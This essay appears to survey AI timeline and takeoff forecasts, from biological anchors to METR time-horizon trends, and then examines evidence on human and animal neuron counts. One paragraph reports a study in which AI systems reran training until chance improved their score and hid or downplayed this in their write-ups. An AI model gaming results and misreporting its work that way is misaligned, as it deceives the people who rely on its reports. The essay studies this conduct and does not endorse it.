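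Pope calculates how large the effect could be. If a brain makes two updates a second, it makes about 1.2 billion in a 20-year generation, while evolution makes one. Even if only one part in 10,000 of that learning survives in the culture, culture advances about 100,000 times faster than genes. This assumes that an update in a brain is worth at least as much as a step of evolution, which is a guess, but culture would still be much faster if the guess were off by a large factor.

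In Pope's view, AI training has no such bottleneck to remove. Developers already put most of their computation into one large training run, and each new model learns from the knowledge that people have written down. Some researchers have tried nesting one learning process inside another, as evolution did with brains. One such method used 10 to 40 times more computation on the inner process, but later work removed almost all of that process and got about the same performance. Nothing here resembles an untapped factor of a billion. Pope still thought a fast takeoff was possible if AIs took over AI research or gathered their own training data, but he expected a smaller jump than the human one.

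Yudkowsky had anticipated the appeal to culture ten years earlier. He accepted that language might be a threshold that a species crosses only once, but doubted that humans were far past it, since people pass on skills slowly, through speech and years of schooling. AIs might copy complete skills from one to another, or run thousands of copies of their best researcher. He also gave the opposing case, that going from no shared knowledge to a little may matter far more than going from a little to a lot. Neither side can measure which is right.

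Pope went further and concluded that forecasters should not use evolution as evidence about the pace of AI at all. *Response to Quintin Pope's Evolution Provides No Evidence* objects that the same standard would rule out almost every argument from precedent. The objection is fair. If culture explains the jump, it is only weak evidence that small changes to a mind have huge effects, but evolution can still be evidence about other things, such as how much brain tissue human abilities require.

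The economist Robin Hanson also emphasises what people share. *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds* describes his position in a 2008 debate with Yudkowsky. He argued that AI would develop as industry did, with many people improving many technologies and building on one another's work, and that no single machine would matter much beside the whole economy. Although he expected this gradual development, Hanson projected a future economy that doubles within weeks or months. He based the projection on the pattern of what he counted as four great accelerations, which were the arrival of animal brains, humans, farming and industry.

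Hanson and Yudkowsky largely agree about the anatomy. In AI Impacts' *Conversation with Robin Hanson*, Hanson reads the research on human uniqueness as suggesting that language and culture came from several modest improvements to the brain, without a clearly different architecture. Yudkowsky likewise thought that human brains look like scaled-up chimpanzee brains. He concludes that a modest change can do a lot, while Hanson concludes that no single change did very much. Hanson said that evidence of important architectural differences between human and other primate brains would influence him.

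Yudkowsky answered that hominids kept their advantage because their genes did not spread to chimpanzees. Countries rarely pull so far ahead of one another, because knowledge spreads between them. Whether one AI project could leave the rest behind would then depend on how well projects keep secrets and whether an improvement to one system works in another, neither of which can be settled by studying hominid history.

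### Byrnes and the undiscovered algorithm

Steven Byrnes reached a similar conclusion in 2025 by a different route. His essay *Foom & Doom 1* does not need AI to improve itself, because he expects the decisive step to be the discovery of a new kind of learning algorithm. His argument runs:

1. The cortex is more or less one uniform learning algorithm, which starts from random settings and accounts for most of human intelligence. (Borrowed from neuroscience.)
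2. The human genome has only about 25,000 genes, which also have to specify the rest of the body, and little evolution separates humans from chimpanzees. (Borrowed from genetics.)
3. People with this one brain design invented farming, science and rockets, which have no straightforward connection to life on the savannah. (Borrowed from human history.)
4. So a fairly simple algorithm is enough for human-level intelligence, and nobody has found it yet. (Inferred from 1 to 3.)
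5. Large language models use a different kind of algorithm and will never reach superintelligence. (A claim about machines, which Byrnes does not defend in the essay.)
6. Once researchers make the simple algorithm work at all impressively, superintelligence will need little more effort or hardware. (A judgement about machines.)

Neuroscientists dispute whether the cortex is uniform, but Byrnes argues that even if it is a patchwork, the whole brain's design still has to fit in the genome.

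A design that fits in the genome must be compact, but it may still be hard to find. Its compactness is also not evidence about whether developers will find it through training or through understanding. Cotra's genome anchor assumed that they would search for it by training, so it still required a huge amount of computation. Byrnes expects people to work the design out by understanding it, and guesses that this will take 5 to 25 years.

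Pope's point about culture applies here too, since the people who built rockets had the same brains as people who had only stone tools, but also had thousands of years of accumulated knowledge. Byrnes notes that children who grow up without a grammatical language can create one, as deaf children did in Nicaragua. That is good evidence that brains do more than imitate, but it doesn't show that people could build rockets without that accumulated knowledge.

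Byrnes's takeoff is sudden because he thinks going from a working algorithm to superintelligence would take only up to 30 person-years of research and up to two calendar years. He compares this to AlphaZero, DeepMind's system that learned board games by playing itself, where reaching the level of a skilled human was hard but passing it took little extra work. An objection in Christiano's style is that speed, size and easy copying could make up for a system's weaknesses before it reached human level, so useful versions would appear early. Byrnes answers that slow progress requires some bottleneck that lets a system do impressive things but holds it back from superintelligence for years, and he cannot think of one. His failure to think of one is weak evidence, because nobody has seen the algorithm.

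Some of Byrnes's readers questioned his claim about language models. One suggested that these models already do roughly what the cortex does and lack only an equivalent of the regions beneath it. If so, researchers could add the missing parts to existing systems, and progress might be much smoother. Byrnes also expected people to discover the new algorithm and language models to remain a research aid, like a search engine.

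The claim about modest hardware brings back the quantities this approach was meant to avoid. Byrnes expects training to take a thousand times less computation than GPT-4's 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP, or about 2 × 10²². Over the billion seconds that Cotra allowed for growing up, that averages 2 × 10¹³ FLOP/s, near the bottom of Carlsmith's range for the brain. At Carlsmith's central figure of 10¹⁵, one lifetime would take 50 times as much computation as Byrnes expects. Memory may be a tighter limit. Byrnes thinks one consumer graphics card might be enough, but such cards hold a few tens of gigabytes. One of his readers pointed out that storing the brain's 100 trillion synapses at a byte each would take 100 terabytes.

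## The case for giving biology little weight

Cotra and Byrnes both started their forecasts from the human brain. Under Cotra's medium-horizon anchor, training would take 3 × 10³⁴ FLOP, while Byrnes expects about 2 × 10²², more than a trillion times less. Their estimates of the brain's computing speed differ only about 50-fold. Most of the gap comes from their beliefs about machines, so the brain may have added little to either forecast.

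Some people give biology little weight because they think it was never very informative about AI. Others think it was a reasonable guide in 2020, when forecasters had little else, but give it little weight now because forecasters can measure AI systems directly. On the second view, forecasters should still use biology where they have no measurements.

### An unknown key and an unknown lock

Yudkowsky argued in a 2021 essay that biology had never been informative about when AI would arrive. The essay is a series of imagined conversations with Moravec and later forecasters, ending with Open Philanthropy. In his view the arrival date depends on how much computing power is available, how much researchers know about building minds, and how much computing power a mind requires given that knowledge. Only the available computing power can be graphed reliably. He suggests that researchers in 1960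 knew so little that, given an unlimited computer, the quick route to AI that needed the least computation might have been to rerun evolution. Researchers who really understood minds could build one with less computation than a brain uses. The computing power required therefore keeps falling as knowledge grows, and nobody can infer it from the brain.

He illustrates this with electricity. The brain runs on about 20 watts, but nobody would predict that AI will arrive once computers can draw 20 watts, because we know that chips and neurons use energy in completely different ways. They also compute differently. A typical neuron fires at most about 200 times a second, so the brain has to do a huge number of operations at once, while a chip can perform billions of steps one after another. We know less about this difference than about the one in energy use, and Yudkowsky thinks that comparing the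 brain's computation with a computer's seems respectable only because of that ignorance.

The example of power consumption proves less than he wanted. Computers could draw 20 watts long before they could do anything interesting, so electrical power was never what held AI back. Limited computation often did hold it back, and AI systems have become more capable as developers used more computation. That makes computation a better quantity to compare, even if nobody knows how much a machine needs to match a brain. But the forecaster needs some independent reason to think a machine needs about as much as a brain uses, and Carlsmith's comparison with the visual cortex depended too much on guesses to supply one.

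Yudkowsky's most successful criticism concerned algorithmic progress, not brains. Cotra assumed that better algorithms halve the computation a task requires every two or three years. Yudkowsky applied this rate to the past and found that someone using only the techniques of 2006 should have been able to build a professional-level Go program with 8 to 16 times the computing power of AlphaGo, DeepMind's system from a decade later. He thought this absurd, since researchers in 2006 could barely train a network more than a few layers deep and had little use for extra computing power. Algorithmic progress did turn out to be the input that made Cotra's date wrong.

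Yudkowsky's own expectations did less well. He thought new methods would make computing power useless as Cotra's unit of measurement, but Astral Codex Ten points out that this had not happened by 2026, and that researchers could still express better algorithms as a multiple of computing power. Yudkowsky also suspected that the GPT design, scaled up to the size of a brain, would level off not far beyond GPT-3. Nobody has run exactly that test, because developers have changed both the design and the training, but systems developed from that design have far surpassed the level he had in mind.

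### What a bound can support

Karnofsky replied that Cotra never made the claim Yudkowsky attacked, that someone would build AI by training a brain-sized network. She argued that by the time somebody can afford to build it that way, somebody will have done so or found a cheaper way. The calculation then gives a rough latest date, and a new method could only make AI arrive earlier.

Yudkowsky had anticipated this, and objected that it assumes the brain-sized network would work at all. Karnofsky thought something close to it probably would, given decades to refine it. He was also unimpressed by what Yudkowsky calls Platt's law, after the writer Charles Platt, that forecasters always put strong AI 30 years away. Cotra's date fitted the pattern, but Karnofsky thought earlier forecasts fitted it only loosely. If strong AI arrived around 2060, his own median estimate, then people who had predicted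 it within "a few decades" had been about right for some time. He also thought Moravec's old forecast was impressive compared with the common view that AI was nowhere in sight.

Karnofsky's bound still holds, but it only limits how late transformative AI might arrive. It was a good answer in 2020 to people who thought transformative AI was centuries off, but it doesn't answer people who expect it soon. Karnofsky accepted that anyone with separate reasons to expect an early date would find nothing in Cotra's report to change their mind. Yet her forecast also gave only about a 10% chance to the early 2030s, and a limit on how late AI might arrive can't justify giving early dates such a low probability. Cotra had treated her result as a rough central estimate because she thought the reasons for moving it earlier and later might roughly cancel out. That was a judgement about AI research, and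 the biology provided no evidence for it. Nearly all the central forecasts of 2026 fall before the 2050s, so the bound now rules out very little that anyone believes.

### If the brain has a secret

Doubting the anchors can also lead to a later forecast. In a 2022 review of Cotra's report, Jennifer Lin suggested that the brain may have a special architecture that current algorithms cannot reach. Rerunning evolution might not find it either, because people would have to decide which designs to search, and they might leave out the right one or include so many that the search never ends.

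The forecaster Daniel Kokotajlo, who later founded the AI Futures Project, summarised the disagreement in a comment, and Lin agreed with his summary. She found this possibility about 50% likely, Cotra about 10%, and Kokotajlo thought he was being generous with 5%. These are hunches, but they matter more than any count of synapses. Suppose that Cotra's other estimates are right and that AI does not arrive this century if the brain has such a secret. Then:

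| Chance that current methods cannot get there | Transformative AI by the early 2050s | By 2100 |
|---|---|---|
| 5% (Kokotajlo) | 53% | 84% |
| 10% (Cotra) | 50% | 80% |
| 50% (Lin) | 28% | 44% |

With Lin's figure, the median moves past the end of the century. Progress since 2022 has favoured Kokotajlo's view, because methods descended from those of 2022 have kept producing new abilities. But the question will stay open until those methods either reach transformative AI or stall.

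Kokotajlo had made a more general argument in a 2021 essay about birds and planes. Evolution tends to produce intricate and efficient things even where a crude design would do the job, so the brain would look much the same whether AI was easy or hard to build. In terms of Bayes' rule, the brain's complexity has a likelihood ratio close to 1. A sceptic around 1900 could have made a similar mistake by arguing that flying machines must be a long way off because birds are intricate, efficient and poorly understood.

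This argument is convincing about complexity, but it doesn't show that AI is easy. The inventors of the aeroplane still needed a light enough engine and a way to steer, and somebody had to realise that these were what mattered. The argument also doesn't fully answer Lin's question of whether a crude design that works is within reach.

Kokotajlo still used Cotra's method, but he replaced her six anchors with his own probabilities for how much computation would be enough, using the anchors as one influence among several. Another commenter objected that this didn't answer the hardest question, because he still had to say how much computation AI needs. That is true, so giving biology less weight doesn't by itself make a forecast earlier or later. Yudkowsky has a character called Humbali who insists that anyone unsure of an early date should move towards Open Philanthropy's later forecast, because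 its probabilities are more spread out. Yudkowsky replies that, by that logic, the humblest forecast might have a median 50,000 years away, which would mean being about 99% sure that AI won't arrive in the next thousand years.

### Measuring the machines

Yudkowsky declined to name a year and expected no good information about timing until AI was nearly here. Forecasters now have measurements that Moravec lacked, the best known of which is METR's *time horizon*. As *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains, METR estimates how long each task takes a human expert, then fits a curve for each AI system that relates task length to the system's chance of success. The horizon is the task length at which that chance is 50%.

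The time horizon was about an hour in March 2025. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) reports horizons of up to 27 hours for public models on a new and harder set of tasks, with a doubling time of about 3.6 months. Obtaining these figures required no knowledge of neurons.

Cotra herself has changed methods. She now works at METR and bases her forecasts of software ability on its trend. In January 2026, her median forecast for the end of the year was a time horizon of 24 hours. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 was then estimated at about 12 hours, and in March she called that forecast much too conservative in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026). METR's November figure is close to her January forecast. The new tasks make the comparison imperfect, but she may have given up on that forecast too quickly.

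The horizon measurements are rough, but their errors are small in calendar time. Opus 4.6 could do nearly everything in the old set of tasks, and few of the remaining ones were long, so its 95% confidence interval ran from 5.3 to 66 hours. METR (2026) also corrected a modelling mistake that had inflated the horizons of recent systems, and the correction lowered them by as much as 20%. At a doubling every 3.6 months, a 20% correction shifts the date by a little over a month, and the whole interval for Opus 4.6 spans about 13 months. By contrast, Carlsmith's range for the brain spans a factor of 10,000. Effective compute would take nearly four years to grow that much even at its recent pace, and in Cotra's model the effect on the date is about twice as large.

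### A trend needs an endpoint

A growth rate gives a date only if the forecaster also knows where the growth has to get to. If the horizon is now *h*, the required horizon is *H* and the doubling time is *d*, then

time remaining = *d* × log₂(*H* / *h*)

The AI Futures Project has guessed that AI will need a horizon of between a few weeks and a few months before it can seriously speed up its own development. If these mean three weeks and three months of full-time work, or roughly 120 and 500 hours, the trend would reach them from 27 hours in about 8 and 15 months. It would reach a horizon of a year's work, or 2,000 hours, in about 22 months. This range is much narrower than the gap between Cotra's lifetime and evolution anchors, which are 13 powers of ten apart. But these estimates assume that the trend continues, and that a horizon on METR's tasks means the same thing in ordinary work.

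There is good reason to doubt the second assumption. METR's tasks are mostly software tasks, and Transformer's *Against the METR graph* criticizes people for treating the results as a forecast for knowledge work in general. Epoch AI found faster progress on three measures of ability, but mainly in programming and mathematics. Computers can check answers in those fields, so developers can train systems on them automatically. Progress elsewhere may not have sped up in the same way.

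AI systems have done worse on work without checkable answers. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) describes two of METR's newer tests. In one, AI systems designed new evaluations, and METR's staff found none of them useful. In the other, AI systems graded philosophical arguments and did worse than people. The computer scientist Sayash Kapoor welcomed the more creative tests and said he was not surprised that AI systems fall short on open-ended tasks. Kinniment and colleagues found that systems are improving on tasks that are hard to score, so this is a lag, though nobody knows how long it will last.

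The most direct test of research ability is probably Epoch AI's, described in *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026). Two systems each got 3,000 hours of AI chip time to invent a better way of training a language model. Their results were compared with a method that human researchers had recently published and neither system had seen. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol achieved 35% of the human method's gain on a generous reading, and 15% after allowing for the slower training its method caused. Anthropic's Fable 5 achieved no real improvement. Both systems repeated nearly identical training runs until chance produced a better score, and they hid this or barely mentioned it in their write-ups. Newer systems that had apparently memorised the published paper did better but still didn't match the human method, so coming up with the idea wasn't the only obstacle.

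This result comes from one method and a handful of attempts, though other evidence supports it. *AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research* describes two case studies on unpublished research questions. AI agents did all the engineering, but the original researchers rejected both results. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, tried six systems on tasks from Epoch AI's own work and found that none met the standard Epoch expects of its employees.

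Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, compared horizons inferred from benchmark scores with those that OpenAI and Google report for work inside their own companies, all at 80% success. For the same systems, the benchmark horizons were 33 times OpenAI's and 41 times Google's. A constant 33-fold gap is five doublings, which would delay the forecast dates by about 18 months. But Naam also found that OpenAI's internal horizon was growing much more slowly than the benchmark trend, in which case no fixed delay would be enough. Because he converted his benchmark horizons from a different index, the direction of his result deserves more trust than the exact ratios.

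Biological anchors can't supply the endpoint missing from METR's trend, because their endpoints are measured in FLOP and nobody knows how many FLOP of training correspond to a month of competent, open-ended work. A forecaster who finds the trend incomplete therefore has a reason to want better tests of real work, but no particular reason to return to estimates based on synapse counts.

Researchers have even begun to measure takeoff directly. In November 2026 METR published a study of how much AI was speeding up research at Anthropic. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that METR found capabilities advancing about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, with a range of 1.3 to 3 times, and attributed most of the acceleration to AI. This is close to the feedback that Yudkowsky compared to a reactor, though a single doubling of speed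 doesn't show that the feedback will sustain itself. Outsiders also can't check much of the evidence. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, and that researchers at both organisations were very unsure how to interpret it.

### Whether Yudkowsky can keep the hominids

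These measurements don't show what happens once AI is well beyond human level. Yudkowsky took his evidence about that from hominids, whose brains kept improving without obviously needing ever more natural selection. Yet in 2021 he told other forecasters that evolution and engineering work too differently for one to reveal much about the other.

Yudkowsky can defend himself by saying that his hominid argument requires only a direction, while predicting a date requires a number. To get a date from evolution's computation, a forecaster has to know how much of it a given amount of engineers' computation could replace. To argue that minds can keep improving without steeply rising effort, it may be enough that evolution achieved this blindly and that engineers are no worse. Yudkowsky made this distinction in 2008, when he wrote that his understanding of intelligence supported only loose, qualitative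 conclusions. He might be able to say "Things should speed up here", but not that a doubling time should halve. He uses biology in the same way in the 2021 essay, where he argues that machines could manage with less computation because brains fall so far short of the physical limits on efficiency.

But Karnofsky's bound has the same form. It holds that a brain's worth of computation was enough for nature, so some multiple of it should be enough for engineers. Yudkowsky rejects this because nobody has shown that the engineers' method would work. His own argument has a similar gap, because it assumes that engineers find improvements no harder to make than natural selection did. When his imaginary Moravec says that evolution is stupid and that engineers with as much computing power should soon catch up, Yudkowsky replies that supercomputers ought then to be better at matching the agility and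 vision of spiders. Their failure to do so is also evidence against his own assumption about engineers.

He could answer that the hominid argument is about what happens after someone has built a human-level system, when the hardest discovery has already been made. This would avoid a contradiction, but it makes the argument weaker than it was in 2013, because improving a trained network may be nothing like adding mutations to an ape's brain. Someone who accepts the 2021 essay can still treat hominid evolution as modest evidence that returns did not collapse on the way to the human level, but can't consistently use it to estimate how fast AI will improve after that.

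## How many neurons a human brain has, and what the number explains

Forecasters who start from the human brain usually assume it has 86 billion neurons. The figure comes from a 2009 study by Frederico Azevedo and colleagues in neuroscientist Suzana Herculano-Houzel's group, and people often cite two of her bolder claims along with it. The first is a scaling rule that primate brains grow roughly in proportion to their number of neurons, so a human brain has about as many as any primate brain of its size would. The second is that the number of neurons in the cortex largely explains why some species are more intelligent than others. The count could be off by a quarter without much affecting the scaling rule, and the claim about intelligence could be wrong even if the count and the scaling rule are both right.

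### Counting a dissolved brain

For years, textbooks gave the number of neurons in the human brain as 100 billion, usually without a reference. In *The Human Brain in Numbers*, Herculano-Houzel (2009) describes asking senior neuroscientists about this figure in 2007. Most thought it was well established, but none could name the study it came from. Nobody had counted the neurons of a whole human brain. The nearest thing to a full count was a 1988 compilation of counts from separate regions, which came to about 85 billion. Newer regional counts would have added up to more than 120 billion.

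The standard method, stereology, is to count cells inside small frames on thin slices of tissue and scale up to the whole volume. This is hard to do well in a brain, because some parts are much more densely packed than others. In 2005 Herculano-Houzel and her colleague Roberto Lent published an alternative, the *isotropic fractionator*, which gets rid of the unevenness by dissolving the tissue. Avelino-de-Souza, Patzke and colleagues (2025), in *Cellular Composition of the Brain of a Northern Minke Whale*, set out the steps:

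1. Cut the brain into pieces and grind each piece in detergent. This breaks the cells open but leaves their nuclei whole.
2. Stain the DNA so that the nuclei glow under a microscope, and shake the liquid until they are evenly spread.
3. Count the nuclei in four tiny samples and scale up to the full volume.
4. Add an antibody that attaches to NeuN, a protein found in the nuclei of neurons, and check at least 500 nuclei to see what share carry it.

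The result for each piece is then

neurons = nuclei per millilitre × millilitres of liquid × share of nuclei with NeuN

When researchers have used this method and careful stereology side by side, the results have agreed. *Stereological estimation of total cell numbers*, from a group that uses stereology, accepts the newer method as reliable for total cell counts, provided that the stain identifies the cells correctly. That condition matters because some kinds of neuron lack NeuN, so the method would count them as other cells.

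### Four men and five women

Azevedo and colleagues examined four men aged 50 to 71 who had died of causes unrelated to the brain. They reported an average of 86.1 billion neurons, with a standard deviation of 8.1 billion. The Oxford mathematician Alain Goriely (2024), in *Eighty-six billion and counting*, worked out the four individual counts from the published summary: 78.8, 79.7, 90.3 and 95.4 billion. He then asked how well four brains can pin down an average. If counts follow a normal distribution, the 95% interval for the true mean is

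mean ± *t* × *s* / √*n* = 86.1 ± 3.18 × 8.1 / √4 ≈ 73 to 99 billion

where *s* is the standard deviation, *n* the number of brains and *t* a multiplier that is large for small samples. With forty brains and the same spread, the interval would run from about 84 to 89 billion.

Goriely found only one other study that counted the neurons of whole human brains. Lent's group published it in 2013, after using the same technique on the brains of five women aged 71 to 84 with no cognitive impairment. Their counts ran from 62 to 72 billion and averaged 67.3 billion, which gives an interval of 61 to 73 billion. That interval only just touches the one from the first study, and every man in the first study had more neurons than every woman in the second. The difference between the averages is about four times its standard error, so it probably isn't just due to chance in which brains the researchers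 got.

None of the obvious explanations accounts well for the difference between the men's and women's counts. The men's brains were heavier, averaging 1,509 grams against the women's 1,291, and scaling the women's count up in proportion would bring it to 78.6 billion. But among the five women, the two lightest brains had the most neurons and the two heaviest had the fewest. Goriely knew of no evidence that men and women with brains of the same weight have different numbers of neurons. The women were older, but healthy ageing seems to destroy few neurons in the cortex. The remaining possibility is that the two teams cut, stored or dried the tissue differently, and nobody has measured how much those differences change the count.

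The neuroscientist Christopher von Bartheld replied that people vary. According to Darwinian Conservatism's *The Very Rough Estimate of 86 Billion Neurons in the Human Brain* (2026), he agreed that it would be absurd to give every brain exactly 86 billion neurons, but still thought approximate figures were worth having. People do vary, but that doesn't explain this gap very well, because variation large enough to separate two groups by 19 billion neurons should also have produced a wider spread within each group.

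Lent (2025) defends the original number in his reply, *Yes, the human brain has around 86 billion neurons*. He presents it as a correction that lowers the old figure of 100 billion by about 15%. He also points out that the same work corrected a second error by finding that glial cells (the brain's supporting cells) are about as numerous as neurons. On the small samples, he stresses how hard it is to study human brains after death. On the method, he stresses how much depends on markers that are both specific to neurons and present in all of them. He thinks accurate counts matter for understanding development and disease, and he recommends using them cautiously.

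Brains are hard to obtain, so a small sample is understandable, but the interval is no narrower for that. Lent's claim that the counts overturned the old glial ratio is better supported. Textbooks had often given ten glial cells for every neuron, and no plausible error in the new method would restore that ratio. The figure of 86 billion neurons fairly describes four men. The average over all nine brains is 76 billion, and Goriely's range for people in general, 61 to 99 billion, is about as precise as anyone can defend.

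The number of neurons in the cortex is even less certain. *The uniqueness of the human brain* lists three studies with averages of 10.2, 16.5 and 21 billion, so the highest is about twice the lowest.

Goriely's whole range changes a forecaster's estimate of the brain's computing rate by less than one doubling of computing power, so it shifts a date by months. Where the neurons are may matter more. Of the 86 billion, 69 billion are in the cerebellum, a structure at the back of the brain that helps control movement and contributes to thinking in ways researchers are still working out. Most of these are small cells that each use about a tenth as much energy as a neuron in the cortex. Bostrom treated the two kinds alike in his calculation, giving every neuron 5,000 synapses.

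### A scaled-up primate brain

Herculano-Houzel's scaling rule describes how brain mass changes with the number of neurons from one species to another:

brain mass ∝ (number of neurons)^*b*

For rodents, the exponent *b* is about 1.55, so a rodent brain with ten times as many neurons is about 35 times as heavy. For primates she found 1.06, so a primate brain with ten times as many neurons is only about 11 times as heavy. Rodent neurons get bigger as their number increases, while primate neurons stay roughly the same size. Avelino-de-Souza and colleagues give a more recent primate exponent of 1.13, which makes the brain about 13 times as heavy. Calling the primate relationship "linear" is therefore a slight exaggeration, but the contrast with rodents is still large.

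She derived the rule from other primates and then used it to predict the human brain. The rule predicts 93 billion neurons for a primate brain of 1.5 kilograms, and the four men averaged 86 billion. A rodent brain of that weight would have only 12 billion. Goriely worried that scientists build scaling laws on the 86 billion figure, but she used the human count to test her rule, and the test was fairly easy to pass. For brains of the women's average weight, the rule predicts about 81 billion neurons, and Lent's group counted 67 billion. Even the lowest of the nine counts is five times the rodent prediction.

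The rule is less accurate for the cortex, where it predicts 25 billion neurons and the men had 16 billion, about a third fewer. Herculano-Houzel called this slightly below expectations, which understates the gap. The prediction for the whole brain was close mainly because it was good for the cerebellum, which has four-fifths of the neurons. So the claim that humans have an ordinary primate brain is weakest for the cortex, the part she considers most important for intelligence.

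The rule also applies only to comparisons between species. *When larger brains do not have more neurons* reports that, among 19 mice of the same age, those with larger brains did not have more neurons, and those with more brain cells had smaller cells on average. Herculano-Houzel warned in 2009 against using her rule to compare people.

In arguments about AI, the scaling rule lends some support to the idea that the human brain is an enlarged version of an existing design, even without an exact count of human neurons. But the rule covers only the number of cells, and a brain with the expected number could still have unusual connections.

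### Elephants and whales

Herculano-Houzel begins her case for the importance of neuron numbers with pairs of animals whose relative abilities don't match their brain sizes. The capybara, a giant rodent, has a heavier brain than the capuchin monkey but behaves much less flexibly, and the capuchin has more neurons. In a chapter of *In the Light of Evolution* (2013), she attributes human abilities simply to the brain's very large number of neurons.

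Larger animals are a harder test. The table gives counts from Herculano-Houzel and from Avelino-de-Souza and colleagues. The elephant's total is calculated from its ratio of cerebellar to cortical neurons.

| Animal | Brain mass | Neurons in the whole brain | Neurons in the cortex |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capybara | 75 g | 1.6 billion | 0.3 billion |
| Capuchin monkey | 52 g | 3.7 billion | 1.1 billion |
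| Human (four men) | 1,509 g | 86 billion | 16 billion |
| Minke whale (2025 count) | 2,684 g | 57 billion | 3.2 billion |
| African elephant | 4,420 g | about 260 billion | 5.6 billion |

In 2009, before anyone had counted the neurons in a whole elephant brain, Herculano-Houzel suggested that it might have far fewer than a human brain. It has about three times as many. Her expectation was right only for the cortex, because the elephant has about 45 neurons in the cerebellum for each one in the cortex, while most mammals have about four. She and her colleagues have proposed that the extra ones control the trunk. This explanation is plausible, but they offered it after seeing the count, which came from a single elephant. The claim that humans have the most neurons now holds only for the cortex.

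Whale neuron counts could refute that version too. Stereologists have reported more than 37 billion neurons in the cortex of the pilot whale, over twice the human figure. Herculano-Houzel's group expected only about 3 billion, based on the scaling rule for cows, giraffes and other relatives of whales. Nobody has recounted a pilot whale, but two teams have now counted neurons in the smaller minke whale. In 2007 Eriksen and Pakkenberg used stereology and found 12.8 billion cortical neurons, an average over five brains according to Darwinian Conservatism (2026). Avelino-de-Souza and colleagues, including Herculano-Houzel, dissolved half of one whale's brain, doubled the result, and got 3.2 billion.

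They blame the difference on undersampling. They say the earlier team examined 12 or 13 slices out of more than 3,000 and counted at most 215 neurons in each brain, probably less than one per frame. But a small sample mostly makes a result noisy. A random count of 215 cells has an error of around 7%, or somewhat more in uneven tissue, so a fourfold excess across five brains would also require a bias. Oversampling the crowded regions of the cortex wouldn't be enough, because the 2007 total implies an average of about 11,300 neurons per milligram of grey matter, while the densest block in the new study had 4,510. The excess might instead come from frames that fell too often on the most crowded layers of the cortex.

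The team also takes the two studies' rough agreement on glial cells as a sign that its own method worked. But the studies could roughly agree even if the stain had failed. If it had missed 9.6 billion neurons in the cortex, the method would have counted them among the 133 billion other cells there, and they would make up only about 7% of that total. The stain does work on whale tissue, though, since it found 54 billion neurons in the same whale's cerebellum.

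The lower count is probably closer to the truth, because it almost exactly matches the prediction from the whale's relatives. But it comes from one animal, and a 1954 count in the fin whale found 6,500 to 7,000 neurons per milligram, between the two minke results. If a careful recount confirmed 37 billion neurons in the pilot whale, it would be very hard to maintain that the number of cortical neurons explains human intelligence.

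### Birds without a cortex

Parrots and crows solve problems about as well as some monkeys, with much smaller brains and no layered cortex. Their equivalent is the *pallium*, in which neurons form clusters instead of layers. According to *Different ways of evolving tool-using brains in teleosts and amniotes*, parrots and songbirds have on average twice as many neurons as primates with brains of the same mass, and some have as many in the pallium as some primates have in the cortex. Neuron counts therefore explain these birds' abilities better than brain size does. *The evolution of brain neuron numbers in amniotes* combines counts from 251 species and concludes that birds and mammals evolved higher neuron numbers independently.

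In *Investigation into the relationship between neuron count and intelligence* (2019), AI Impacts tried to compare bird and primate brains directly. The researchers matched a squirrel monkey with a blue-and-yellow macaw, at a little over 3 billion neurons each, and an owl monkey with a grey parrot, at about half that. They collected reports of how these animals and their close relatives behave in the wild, removed clues to which were birds, and asked 83 people, many of them online workers, to judge how intelligent the behaviour was. The participants rated the two animals with more neurons higher overall, mainly because those animals used tools. They rated neither birds nor primates above the other.

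AI Impacts wanted to know whether a primate-style brain is unusually good at producing intelligence. If two very different arrangements do equally well, then more than one design works, and such designs may be fairly easy to find given enough neurons. The survey is slight evidence for this, regardless of how many people took part, because they compared only four kinds of animal and a single behaviour decided most of the result.

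The survey also counts slightly against the claim about cortical neurons. AI Impacts matched the animals on neurons in the whole brain, but birds have most of theirs in the forebrain, which is largely pallium, while monkeys have most of theirs in the cerebellum. The grey parrot therefore has around 800 million forebrain neurons or more, against 442 million in the owl monkey's cortex. If cortical or pallial neurons were what mattered, the parrot should have come out ahead of the monkey, though the survey was probably too crude to detect such a difference.

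### How clever was *Tyrannosaurus*?

In 2023 Herculano-Houzel used neuron counts to estimate the intelligence of dinosaurs. She took the size of the forebrain from casts of the skull cavity, converted it into a neuron count, and proposed that *Tyrannosaurus rex* shared important mental abilities with monkeys and apes. Kai Caspar and colleagues rejected this in 2024. In many reptiles the brain fills only part of the skull cavity, and nobody knows how densely a dinosaur's neurons were packed. Jensen and colleagues then criticised Caspar's group on many other points but agreed that the counts for dinosaurs are too vague to support conclusions about their intelligence.

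*Phylogenetically informed predictions outperform predictive equations in real and simulated data* shows in simulations that estimates for a species get less certain the longer ago it split from the relatives used to predict it. *Tyrannosaurus* is therefore a poor candidate for a precise estimate, because its nearest living relatives are birds, which are highly modified, and its next nearest are crocodiles.

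The more important disagreement is about living animals. In *Endothermy, neuron counts, and other issues*, Caspar, Gutiérrez-Ibáñez and colleagues (2025) accept that neuron counts are related to intelligence but consider them a noisy guide to it. They calculate that body mass alone explains about 80% of the variation in forebrain neuron counts among mammals, 90% among primates and 60% among birds. Some of a larger animal's extra neurons may therefore help run its larger body. Body size can't explain every difference, since a crow has vastly more neurons than a lizard of the same weight, but it makes simple comparisons of total neuron counts hard to interpret.

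They also found surprisingly few direct tests, and knew of only one study that used measured neuron counts and accounted for similarities between related species. In that study, birds with more neurons more often invented new ways of feeding in the wild. Within species, guppies bred for larger brains have more neurons and perform better, but mice with more neurons do not perform better, and the human evidence is mixed. Caspar's group had earlier argued that whales were a counterexample, having more cortical neurons than people without being cleverer, but withdrew that argument after the new minke count.

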